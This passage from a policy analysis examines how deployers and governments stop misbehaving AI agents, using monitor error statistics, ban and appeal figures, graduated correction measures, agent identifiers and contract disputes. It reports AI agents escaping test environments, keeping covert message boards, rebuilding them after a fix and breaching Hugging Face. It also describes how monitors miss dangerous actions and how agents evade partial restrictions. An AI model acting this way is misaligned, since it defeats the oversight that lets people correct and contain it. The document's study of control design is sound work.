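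Across all 10 million sessions, shutting down every session the monitor flagged would cost harmless customers about $500,000 and prevent less than $20,000 in losses. Pausing the same sessions would cost those customers about $10,000, and would be worthwhile if the pause prevented most of the harm. Shutting down only the sessions still flagged after the second check would cost harmless customers about $5,000 and prevent about $18,800 in losses.

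The civil courts' standard, "more likely than not", corresponds to the case where the cost of a stop (*C*) equals the possible harm (*L*). When the possible harm is much greater, waiting for a 50% probability means waiting too long.

One practical problem with the rule is that nobody knows its inputs precisely. If 1 session in a million were harmful, instead of 1 in 100,000, only about 0.1% of the flags would be right and even the $1 pause would not be worthwhile. A deployer can't easily tell which rate is correct, because its records omit harm that nobody noticed.

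Averages also ignore whether a loss can be repaired. A customer can usually resume a paused task but can't recover a deleted archive, which is a reason to stop sooner than the rule suggests. Yet the possibility of huge, irreversible harm can justify almost any shutdown. If an official claims that a model might cause $1 trillion in damage, a probability of only about 1 in 20,000 would justify a shutdown costing $50 million, and no one can reliably distinguish a danger of 1 in 20,000 from one of 1 in a million. For a stop this broad, the official should also have to cite specific evidence of what the agents did or can do.

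The harm from a wrong decision also often falls on someone other than the decider. OpenAI ran the July tests, but Hugging Face suffered the intrusion. A deployer will stop too many agents if it fears bad publicity more than losing a customer, and too few if it mainly fears losing revenue, though in either case it can believe that it is following the rule.

### Error rates of a real monitor

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, used to ask its user by default to approve each command that might do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor, itself an AI model, that takes over these approvals. A quick first pass, which errs on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flags. With both passes, the monitor blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but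 missed 17% of dangerous ones.

The first figure comes from 10,000 actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using. The second comes from only 52 dangerous actions that agents attempted in real sessions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The second pass uses the same information as the first, with a different final instruction, so it is not independent. It still removed about 95% of the false flags, but it also dropped about 11% of the correct ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the monitor took this as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's history.

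The user could have settled that question in a few seconds. This is a practical case of Perez's question about epistemic standing, or whose knowledge counts. The person who gave the instruction has evidence that the monitor lacks, at least when the danger is an overeager agent, but asking the user doesn't help when the user is planning a crime.

Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate adds up over a long task. If errors were random, an agent that took 200 harmless actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one needless block. Anthropic makes this tolerable by limiting how much each block disrupts the task. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. The software stops the agent and turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session. If no user is present, it ends the process instead.

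Other tests of the same product produced very different error rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 253 actions, in which the researchers placed things the agent was allowed to change next to things it was not. The monitor missed 81% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. An AI model did the labelling, with some human verification. The scenarios, of which BestHub says there were 128, were deliberately ambiguous, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary use.

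Yet 27 of the monitor's 49 blocks in this test (55%) were right, because more than half of the actions were unauthorised. The monitor in the earlier illustration was far more accurate, but only 1% of its flags were right. The miss rate also differed when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the monitor with synthetic attacks. It fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the monitor, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A law requiring agent monitors to be "95% accurate" would mean little unless it also specified the test cases.

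### What account bans and appeals reveal

Banning an account stops every agent the customer runs through it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. The table compares this total with figures from the January 2026 edition, the August 2025 edition and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages are calculated from the rounded totals.

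| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

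Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Either more mistaken bans or a more generous appeals team would produce this pattern, and the totals can't show which one did.

The 0.37% of bans that were reversed probably understates the error rate, because more than 96% of the banned accounts never appealed. A spammer with a throwaway account has no reason to appeal, but a wrongly banned customer may also not bother and move to a competitor instead. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. It is probably still higher than the 42,000 reversals, although some of those may have been second chances for people who did break the rules.

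The bans also cover much more than agents. Anthropic bans accounts for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaching its terms of service or signing up from countries it does not serve. The totals count a person asking a chatbot for something forbidden together with an agent attacking a website, so nobody can calculate from them how often Anthropic wrongly stops an agent.

OpenAI's public figures are even less useful for this purpose. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI said that software warns users automatically and may close the accounts of repeat offenders, but trained staff typically review individual violations that could lead to a ban. A person also reviews each appeal. The company gave no error rate for bans. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings under the heading for suspensions, so the suspension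 figures include people who kept their access.

Social media and other online platforms offer a rough comparison. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal procedures over two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Many of those decisions concerned single posts, which harm a user much less than losing an account, so the platforms' higher reversal rate doesn't show that AI companies make fewer mistakes. Developers could better estimate their own error rate by reviewing a random sample of a few thousand bans that nobody appealed, with a separate count for accounts running agents.

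### OpenAI's missed alarms and its letter to Congress

A correct alarm is useless if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their staff closed a known security hole, rebuilt the server that the agents had been misusing, and resumed the tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

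Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Democrat, points out in a letter to OpenAI about the intrusion that the company's own security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July. The tests continued after both alarms.

OpenAI has since begun to treat unresolved doubt as a reason to pause. When its monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The decision rule supports this for internal tests of hacking ability, where trouble is fairly likely, a pause causes little disruption and an escape can harm outsiders. The 30-minute rule would be a poor one for every flag on a consumer service, because spending 30 minutes on each of the roughly 10,000 flags in the illustration would take about 5,000 hours of work a month.

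OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, and a monitor can easily catch an attack that its designers have studied. The monitoring's false-alarm rate on ordinary research would better show whether staff could take every alert seriously.

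OpenAI answered questions from Casar and another House Democrat, Doris Matsui, in a letter that Casar dates to 31 August and that became public in early September. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) quotes the company as saying its engineers are developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) links this to a fuller description in OpenAI's August account, where the company promises "tiered responses" to misbehaviour and, as the end goal, "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

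For now, people make the decision. In a technical report published alongside that account, OpenAI describes an intermediate step, software that would end a test if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. The company is still developing the framework that will sort behaviour by severity, so it isn't clear how strong the evidence will have to be before the software ends a test. OpenAI also declined to give Casar the logs of the incident. Without such records, outsiders can't check how often OpenAI's alarms are right.

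### Which stops need a person

People often approve commands without reading them closely, so requiring human approval does not reliably guard against both kinds of mistake. In the study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

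The company has an interest in this result because it sells the product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Because the study planted only dangerous commands, it measured how often those got through but not how often safe commands were blocked needlessly. Even so, the gap is very large, and it fits how users behave outside the study. They approve 97% of requests for single commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. People seem to exercise more judgment when software asks them less often and about something more substantial.

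Software can therefore reasonably block a single action or pause a single session without asking anyone first. A mistake does little harm, the user can usually undo it, and a person who had to approve each block would soon stop paying attention. A person should decide whether to impose a permanent ban or withdraw a model from all customers, because a mistake there does much more harm and there is usually time to consult the user, the affected website and the records. The reviewer needs some of that evidence, because someone who sees only the monitor's verdict is likely to repeat its mistakes. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to systems that a business depends on.

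The main argument for letting software carry out a full shutdown alone is that it can act faster than a person. The Hugging Face case supports this argument less than one might expect. About 19 hours passed between when the agents shared working Hugging Face credentials and when they first extracted secrets from the company's servers. A person given 30 minutes to respond could have intervened in that time, if an alarm had reached someone with the authority and a duty to act. Future agents may act faster and leave less time. For dangerous tests, an automatic pause when nobody responds to an alarm already makes sense.

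With automatic stops, one faulty update to a monitor could halt millions of harmless agents within minutes. A deployer could limit the damage by capping how many sessions the software may stop without a person's approval. The cap would have to be high enough for the software to contain a real outbreak, which in July would have meant stopping about 700 agents at once.

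## Stopping no more than the danger requires

Even when an alarm about an agent is reliable, someone still has to decide how to respond. Most faults call for something milder than a shutdown. A graduated response uses a range of measures, from mild to severe, matched to the danger.

Suppose a small wholesaler uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices, pay them and answer emails about them. One morning the agent starts sending every supplier dozens of copies of the same reminder. The table lists eight possible responses.

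| Measure | Effect on the wholesaler | Who can do it | Who else it affects | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the user | The owner learns of the duplicates | Deployer or service provider | Nobody | Nothing to reverse |
| Ask for approval | Each email waits for the owner's consent | User or deployer | Suppliers, who wait longer for replies | Very easy: change a setting |
| Limit the rate | The agent can send five emails an hour | Deployer or service provider; a compute provider can slow the whole machine | Few people, unless the limit covers all customers | Very easy, though a backlog may build up |
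| Remove one tool or permission | The agent loses email but still checks and pays invoices | User, deployer, or the service provider that granted access | Suppliers expecting a reply | Easy: restore the permission |
| Pause one running agent | Invoices, payments and emails all halt | User or deployer; the compute provider if the agent has its own machine | Suppliers expecting payment | Easy if the software saved the agent's progress |
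| Suspend an account | The wholesaler's stock-ordering agent halts too | Deployer, service provider or compute provider | Staff and customers who rely on any of its agents | Access can return quickly, but missed work may be lost |
| Disable a capability | No agent on the service can send email | Deployer | Every customer who uses that capability | Easy for the deployer; customers must repair their own interrupted work |
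| Withdraw a model | Every agent running on the model halts | Deployer, sometimes on a government's order | All the model's customers and the people they serve | Hardest: some customers will have rebuilt their systems around another model |

The order is approximate because the severity of a stop depends on both how much of each customer's work it interrupts and how many customers it affects. Suspending the wholesaler's account stops everything one business does with agents. Disabling email interrupts much less of each customer's work, but it may affect a million customers, so disabling a single feature can do more damage in total than suspending a few hundred accounts.

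A measure can also do more good than harm and still be excessive. Suppose the fault would cause an expected $1,000 of damage. Removing the agent's email tool would prevent $900 of it and cost the wholesaler $20 in delayed replies. Pausing the agent would prevent all $1,000 but cost $200, because payments would halt as well. The pause is much better than doing nothing, but compared with removing the email tool, it prevents only $100 more damage and costs $180 more. The wholesaler should therefore remove the tool and leave the agent running. Whoever chooses a stop should compare it with the next milder one, as well as with doing nothing.

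### Deployment corrections

The idea of giving AI developers a range of partial stops comes largely from *Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They adapted the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents to cases where a model proves dangerous after its release. They focused on catastrophes, such as several million deaths, but wanted milder options partly so that developers would be readier to act as a precaution. A company whose only option is a full shutdown may wait too long to use it.

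They sort the corrections into five classes:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking one customer or admitting only approved ones;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on requests per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering the model's outputs or shortening the text it can take into account;
- restrictions on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or disconnecting the model from other software;
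- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

A developer can combine these. In one of the paper's two invented cases, a company raises its hourly limit on customers' requests. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now run continuously. Somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government, and a network of other agents hunts for trade secrets about computer chips. The company doesn't know who is directing that network, so it restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits.

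The limit was mild for each customer but covered nearly all of them, including many who had done nothing wrong. It still disrupted them far less than a shutdown would have. The exemption worked only because the company had listed its critical customers before the emergency.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls access. The framework also can't single out anything smaller than a user, so stopping one faulty agent could also stop the nineteen others that user is running. This gap has become more important as people use more agents.

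### Two lists in the Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a draft before the U.S. Congress, uses the 2023 paper's term but would not require companies to adopt the paper's approach. The draft contains two lists of measures. Companies would have to be able to carry out everything on the first list: stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

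The second list is a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Its measures range from slowing the system or reducing its computing power, to disabling a capability, to suspending the system and shutting it down. It also includes moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to "consider" requiring companies to build these measures.

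An order "may include" actions from the first list but need not, so the Secretary could order something milder. But a company that was never required to build a switch for turning off a single capability may not have one. If the danger in an emergency came from one capability that all customers used, the Secretary might have to choose between leaving it available and shutting down the whole system.

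The two lists also apply at different times. The graduated framework applies when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident, while the emergency power begins only after an incident has occurred. On this reading, companies would use the milder measures themselves before the government could order anything. This makes good use of the deployer's better knowledge of the task, but it depends on companies having the measures ready.

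Moving work to an earlier version would spare customers much of the disruption if that version doesn't share the fault. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a developer may have to withdraw previous versions too when it can't tell whether going back would solve the problem. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider whether the graduated measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the draft does not repeat this duty for emergency orders.

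Congress could deal with most of this by requiring the graduated measures instead of asking the Secretary to consider them, and by applying the infrastructure check to orders. It could also add pausing a single agent, which is on neither list. The cost to small firms is a weak objection because the draft already exempts them.

### Telling one agent from another

To pause one agent, the deployer has to know which one is misbehaving. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues describe an agent that spams forums. Websites' existing tools don't identify such an agent precisely enough. They explain that a forum can revoke the agent's access token, the digital key it uses to log in, but that token doesn't identify the agent on the next forum. If a complaint names the user's account, the deployer can identify the user but not which of the user's agents is at fault.

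The proposed identifier has one part for the AI system and another for the "instance", roughly a single continuous session with one user. If a user has five agents running and three forums complain about the same identifier, the deployer can pause that agent while the other four keep booking trains or comparing insurance.

Limiting a shutdown to the agents that pose a danger is harder when agents can start other agents. Chan and colleagues propose linking each new agent's identifier to that of the agent that created it, so an investigator who finds one agent sending spam can trace the rest. But a user can break the link by manually copying the contents of one session into a new one. Identifiers are therefore much more useful for containing a fault than for stopping a determined user, who can start another agent in seconds. Suspending that user's account may be the narrowest measure that works.

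Organisations can already apply the same principle to their own agents. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent workload its own identity on the cloud platform where it runs. The organisation can then use the platform's ordinary controls to revoke that agent's access to particular resources. This requires no agreement with anyone else on the internet, but it doesn't help outside websites recognise the agent.

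The main drawback of identifiers that outsiders can read is the risk to privacy. A random identifier reveals nothing about a user by itself, but the times and details of an agent's actions may. Websites could use the identifier to track an agent from site to site, much as they use cookies to track people. The deployer's database linking identifiers to accounts would be valuable to hackers, and an overreaching government could demand it. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different parties different information, so that a shop might see the identifier but only an authority could see the user's identity. They admit that anyone who obtains the information may pass it on.

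The other drawback affects people who run their own agents, because they have no deployer to issue the identifiers that websites might demand. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of security certificates to websites, as a possible model for giving these agents identifiers, but leave the details to future work. They recommend that services limit how often agents without identifiers can make requests, instead of excluding them. That is a fair compromise for a forum, where the main danger is volume, but it is less suitable for a bank, where one large transfer can do all the damage. Chan and colleagues accept that banks might require identifiers for such transactions.

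### The harm done by an abrupt stop

Stopping an agent can cause damage if it interrupts a task at the wrong moment. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has told the bank to pay a supplier but has not yet marked the invoice as paid. As Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction already sent to another system. An employee who takes over could see an unpaid invoice and pay it again, and so could the agent if somebody restarted it without checking.

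ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* gives the examples of a software migration, a customer's request and a report. The report can usually wait. An interrupted migration is more serious because it may leave a company's records split between the old system and the new one.

One remedy is to let the agent reach a safe point first. The software finishes or reverses the current step, records what the agent has done, and then halts it. This suits the wholesaler's agent, whose fault has nothing to do with payments. It would be reckless with an agent that was copying stolen passwords, because the agent might finish copying them in those few extra seconds.

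Withdrawing a model causes these interruptions for all its customers. Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few leading models, while large ones can afford a range of them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could cost lives. They recommend that developers arrange fallbacks for their customers, starting with the safety-critical ones, and warn customers in their contracts that access may be restricted.

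They also worry that companies will be slower to stop a dangerous model when other products depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it. Fallbacks therefore help to prevent companies from leaving a dangerous model running, and they also limit the harm when a model is stopped wrongly.

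Some faults don't require an interruption. Check Point, a security company, recommends "steering", in which software compares each action an agent plans with its original task, blocks dangerous actions and suggests safe alternatives. ETN reports that in Check Point's own experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did with no safeguard. Check Point has products to sell, and it ran the tests in a research setting. Still, its warning that people will find ways round security software that interrupts them too often is plausible.

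### The UK's advice on emergency controls

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that build or operate agents. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. Ending the agent's own program may not be enough, so they should also be able to restrict its network access and break its connection to the model.

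An agent can't reach anybody else's systems without a network connection, and it can't choose its next step without its model. Cutting off either one doesn't necessarily cancel an instruction that another system has already accepted.

An organisation that follows this advice would disconnect only its own agents, and the model would go on serving everyone else. The advice is that the organisation should be able to disconnect them, not that it always should, so it can use a milder measure when that is enough. Other parts of the advice make milder stops easier. Each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire as soon as practicable. For riskier work, people should oversee the agent, either by approving its actions beforehand or by watching and stepping in.

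Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that organisations should make it as easy as possible for outsiders to trace an agent's activity back to them. In July, Hugging Face had no information identifying the agents' operator, so it could defend its own systems but could not ask the operator to halt the agents.

Earlier NCSC guidance tells organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Many organisations have not prepared even for a full stop. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals worked for organisations with no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

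In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a test in which staff give an agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, they withdraw its permission. They then check independently whether the queued changes stopped, whether the agent's credentials still work, and whether any tasks it had handed to other agents also ended. Staff could also use the drill to find out what a stop leaves unfinished.

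ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC has separately advised defenders to automate the lowest-risk security actions first. These often involve advising a person instead of changing a system. By that reasoning, a warning is the easiest measure on the ladder to automate. Dave Chismon of the NCSC cautions that proving an action is low-risk still needs research. For instance, removing one permission from an agent could seem harmless even though a hospital's ordering system relies on it.

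### When a mild measure leaves a dangerous agent running

Every measure milder than a pause lets the agent continue, and some work only if the agent cooperates or somebody is paying attention. A user may not read a warning. An agent may ignore an instruction to stop, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that such an instruction achieves little while the agent can still use its tools. A rate limit helps against duplicate reminders but does almost nothing to stop an agent from leaking a password, which takes only one message.

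Partial measures can also fail because agents find another route, as OpenAI's did in July when they replaced their message board within days.

The wholesaler's calculation changes if the agent might evade the restriction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent, after losing its email tool, will send the reminders through suppliers' website forms. Removing the tool then prevents an average of $720 in damage instead of $900. The pause prevents another $280 for an extra $180, so it becomes the better choice. On these figures, the pause is better whenever the chance of evasion exceeds about 9%. For an agent that has already got round one restriction, the chance is probably much higher, so whoever is in charge should skip the measures it could evade.

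The likely damage and an agent's ability to evade control are better guides to whether to stop it than the cause of its misbehaviour. Check Point's simpler rule relies on the cause. It would stop an agent immediately and automatically if an attacker has hijacked it, and steer an agent that is merely pursuing its own task too zealously. But Check Point's own example of excessive zeal is the attack on Hugging Face, a break-in by hundreds of agents working together. No outsider had hijacked those agents, yet steering them one action at a time would have been a poor response.

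A broad stop is easiest to justify when stopping the harmless agents does little damage. In July AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, contained its agents' unsanctioned actions within about an hour of discovering them. The ten harmful runs were among 122 runs of a single hacking challenge. In such a test, an institute has no reason to identify the harmful runs before halting every run, because halting the harmless ones loses only some research time. If the 122 agents had been handling hospital orders, it would have been worth trying much harder to find the ten harmful ones.

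A broad stop to a public service is proportionate if narrower ones would probably fail and the resulting harm would be worse than the disruption. The second invented case from O'Brien and colleagues meets that test. In it, attackers use a leaked rival model to write requests that get past a company's filters, and the company's model gives out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company automatically removes users caught doing this, but it can't close the gaps fast enough. It considers keeping the model available to approved customers, then realises that the attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts. It therefore withdraws the model from everyone until it has retrained and tested its defences.

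Both parts of the test matter. If the same attack had produced only insults, withdrawing the model would have been excessive, even if the filters were just as easy to bypass. If the company had been able to protect its approved customers' accounts, it should have let those customers keep the model, even though the danger was severe.

Sometimes a stop is broad only because nobody has built a narrower one, as with Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 from every user in June. During an emergency, a company can't build identifiers, separate switches for each capability or a list of critical customers. If it hasn't built them beforehand, a broad stop may still be the least bad choice, but the company or the regulator should then have to build the missing control before the next emergency.

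## Limits on deployers and model developers

A deployer that can shut off each agent, account or capability separately can stop a dangerous agent without stopping others. It can also use that power against a harmless customer who has become a competitor. The customer's contract with the deployer is usually the first limit on this, and for many customers the only one that matters in practice.

### What the contracts allow

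OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals outside Europe. OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it determines that the customer broke its rules, that the law requires it, or that the customer's use "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. The terms set no minimum size or probability for that risk or harm, so the last condition could cover almost any agent that can spend money, even one that makes only small purchases.

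A customer who thinks OpenAI suspended their account by mistake can appeal to its support team. OpenAI introduced this right in November 2023, according to Bai's *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (2023). But the terms don't guarantee a suspended customer advance notice, reasons or a deadline for a reply, and payments are non-refundable unless the law requires otherwise. Customers have more protection if OpenAI discontinues the whole service, because it must then give them advance notice and refund prepaid, unused services.

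Suing OpenAI over a mistaken suspension is rarely worthwhile. Its terms exclude lost profits and cap its liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's last 12 months of payments. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if the suspension ruined a $5,000 order that an agent was placing. The customer must also spend up to 60 days trying to settle informally before starting arbitration, but can still use small claims court.

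Google makes firmer promises. Under the May 2024 version of its general terms, it gives advance notice when reasonably possible, explains its reason and lets the customer fix the problem. It can skip these steps if they would cause harm, break the law or compromise an investigation, and the customer can also appeal. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms were closer to OpenAI's. They let Anthropic cut off anyone it believed to be in breach, without notice, and subscribers removed for this reason were not entitled to a refund. Google's terms show that a company can promise notice and reasons while keeping the power to act at once in an emergency.

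OpenAI's promises also vary by type of customer. Europeans have separate terms, which OpenAI's *Terms of Use updates* describes as more open about when the company suspends accounts, what process it follows and how to appeal. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) let it remove a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that a user has built, at any time, for any reason and without notice. Developers who use its ordinary models usually get six months' notice before OpenAI retires one, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

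A long notice period makes sense when a developer retires a model, because nothing dangerous is happening, but not when an agent is breaking into a hospital's computer systems. But the contracts often give individual customers the least notice, whatever the reason for the stop, and give the most notice to customers affected by a routine product change.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra, at all.

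OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company made the decision because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. OpenAI doubted this because Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the platform, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. OpenAI added that advancing capabilities gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra.

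Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Musk called training on rivals' outputs an industry standard, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Access Revoked*. The consultancy IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that, whatever the motive, the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

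OpenAI's conduct suggests that it was not responding to dangerous agents. It left its existing models running in Cursor for another 11 weeks. Even after the cut-off, programmers could still have used OpenAI's models there with their own API keys, which connect software to a model and bill the programmer directly, so the same person could have run the same agent on the same task the next day. OpenAI objected to SpaceX as a contracting partner, and distillation by a rival mainly causes commercial harm. The refusal to supply Astra was more plausibly a safety measure, since a supplier may reasonably want more assurance before giving a more capable model to a partner it distrusts.

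The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. The models now include Astra. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the deal includes stronger protections on the use of models and their outputs, and neither company disclosed the financial terms.

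If those protections work, the refusal was useful, because OpenAI might not have obtained them while supplying Cursor on the old terms. But the threat of a cut-off could also have gotten OpenAI a higher price. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much OpenAI gained in protections and how much in price.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf, another coding tool, had less time to prepare. In June 2025 Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice before withdrawing most of its access to three Claude models. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that Anthropic did this mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also cited a shortage of computing power.

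Windsurf, which competed with Anthropic's own Claude Code, answered that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry. Kaplan's preference for lasting partners explains why Windsurf in particular lost its share of computing power. The shortage may have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf.

Anthropic's refusal was openly commercial, since Kaplan didn't claim that Windsurf's users were dangerous. It was still more disruptive than OpenAI's treatment of Cursor, and it rested on a prediction that OpenAI would own Windsurf. Van Klinken's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) notes that Windsurf was still independent, as far as outsiders knew. OpenAI's purchase later fell through, and another AI coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf that July.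 A notice period of a month or two would have given Anthropic time to learn that OpenAI would not own Windsurf.

Competition lessened the effects of both disputes. Windsurf cut the price of Google's Gemini model for its users, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor on the day that OpenAI announced its withdrawal, according to AI Central. A programmer can often switch models from a menu, but a business that has tuned its agents to one model's behavior will need longer.

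### Outside software on a flat-rate subscription

In 2026 the disputes reached individual subscribers. Developers commonly sell a flat-rate subscription for their own apps and a metered API for other software. In January Anthropic blocked outside coding tools, such as OpenCode, that had been using customers' Claude subscriptions by presenting themselves as Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said these tools created unusual traffic without the usual diagnostic data, which made customers' problems hard to solve. He acknowledged that abuse filters had banned some accounts by mistake.

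In April Anthropic went further and stopped letting subscriptions cover use through OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, because such tools strained its systems. Customers could still run OpenClaw on Claude if they paid separately. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI by then, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product before locking out the open-source one.

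Companies have some reason to limit heavy use by agents. They price flat-rate plans on the assumption that most people use them lightly, and an agent that works all night breaks that assumption. But a limit on each subscriber's computing would solve the problem whichever software the subscriber prefers. Capacity alone therefore can't explain why a company would allow heavy use through its own agent and forbid the same amount through a competitor's. The better diagnostic data a company gets from its own agent might explain it, although Anthropic could offer outside tools a way to supply that data.

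### Telling a safety stop from a business refusal

Checking whether a company treats comparable customers alike is easier than proving its motives. If a deployer suspends one customer for letting agents send 10,000 messages an hour, it should suspend another for doing the same, whether or not either competes with it. If the company exempts its own product, it should explain why.

The speed of a shutdown is another clue to whether the company considers the agent dangerous. If it does, it should want to halt the agent immediately and be willing to let it return once someone has fixed the fault. Eleven weeks' notice is considerate to customers, but it is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. Short notice doesn't show that an agent is dangerous, however, since Windsurf's very short notice had nothing to do with danger.

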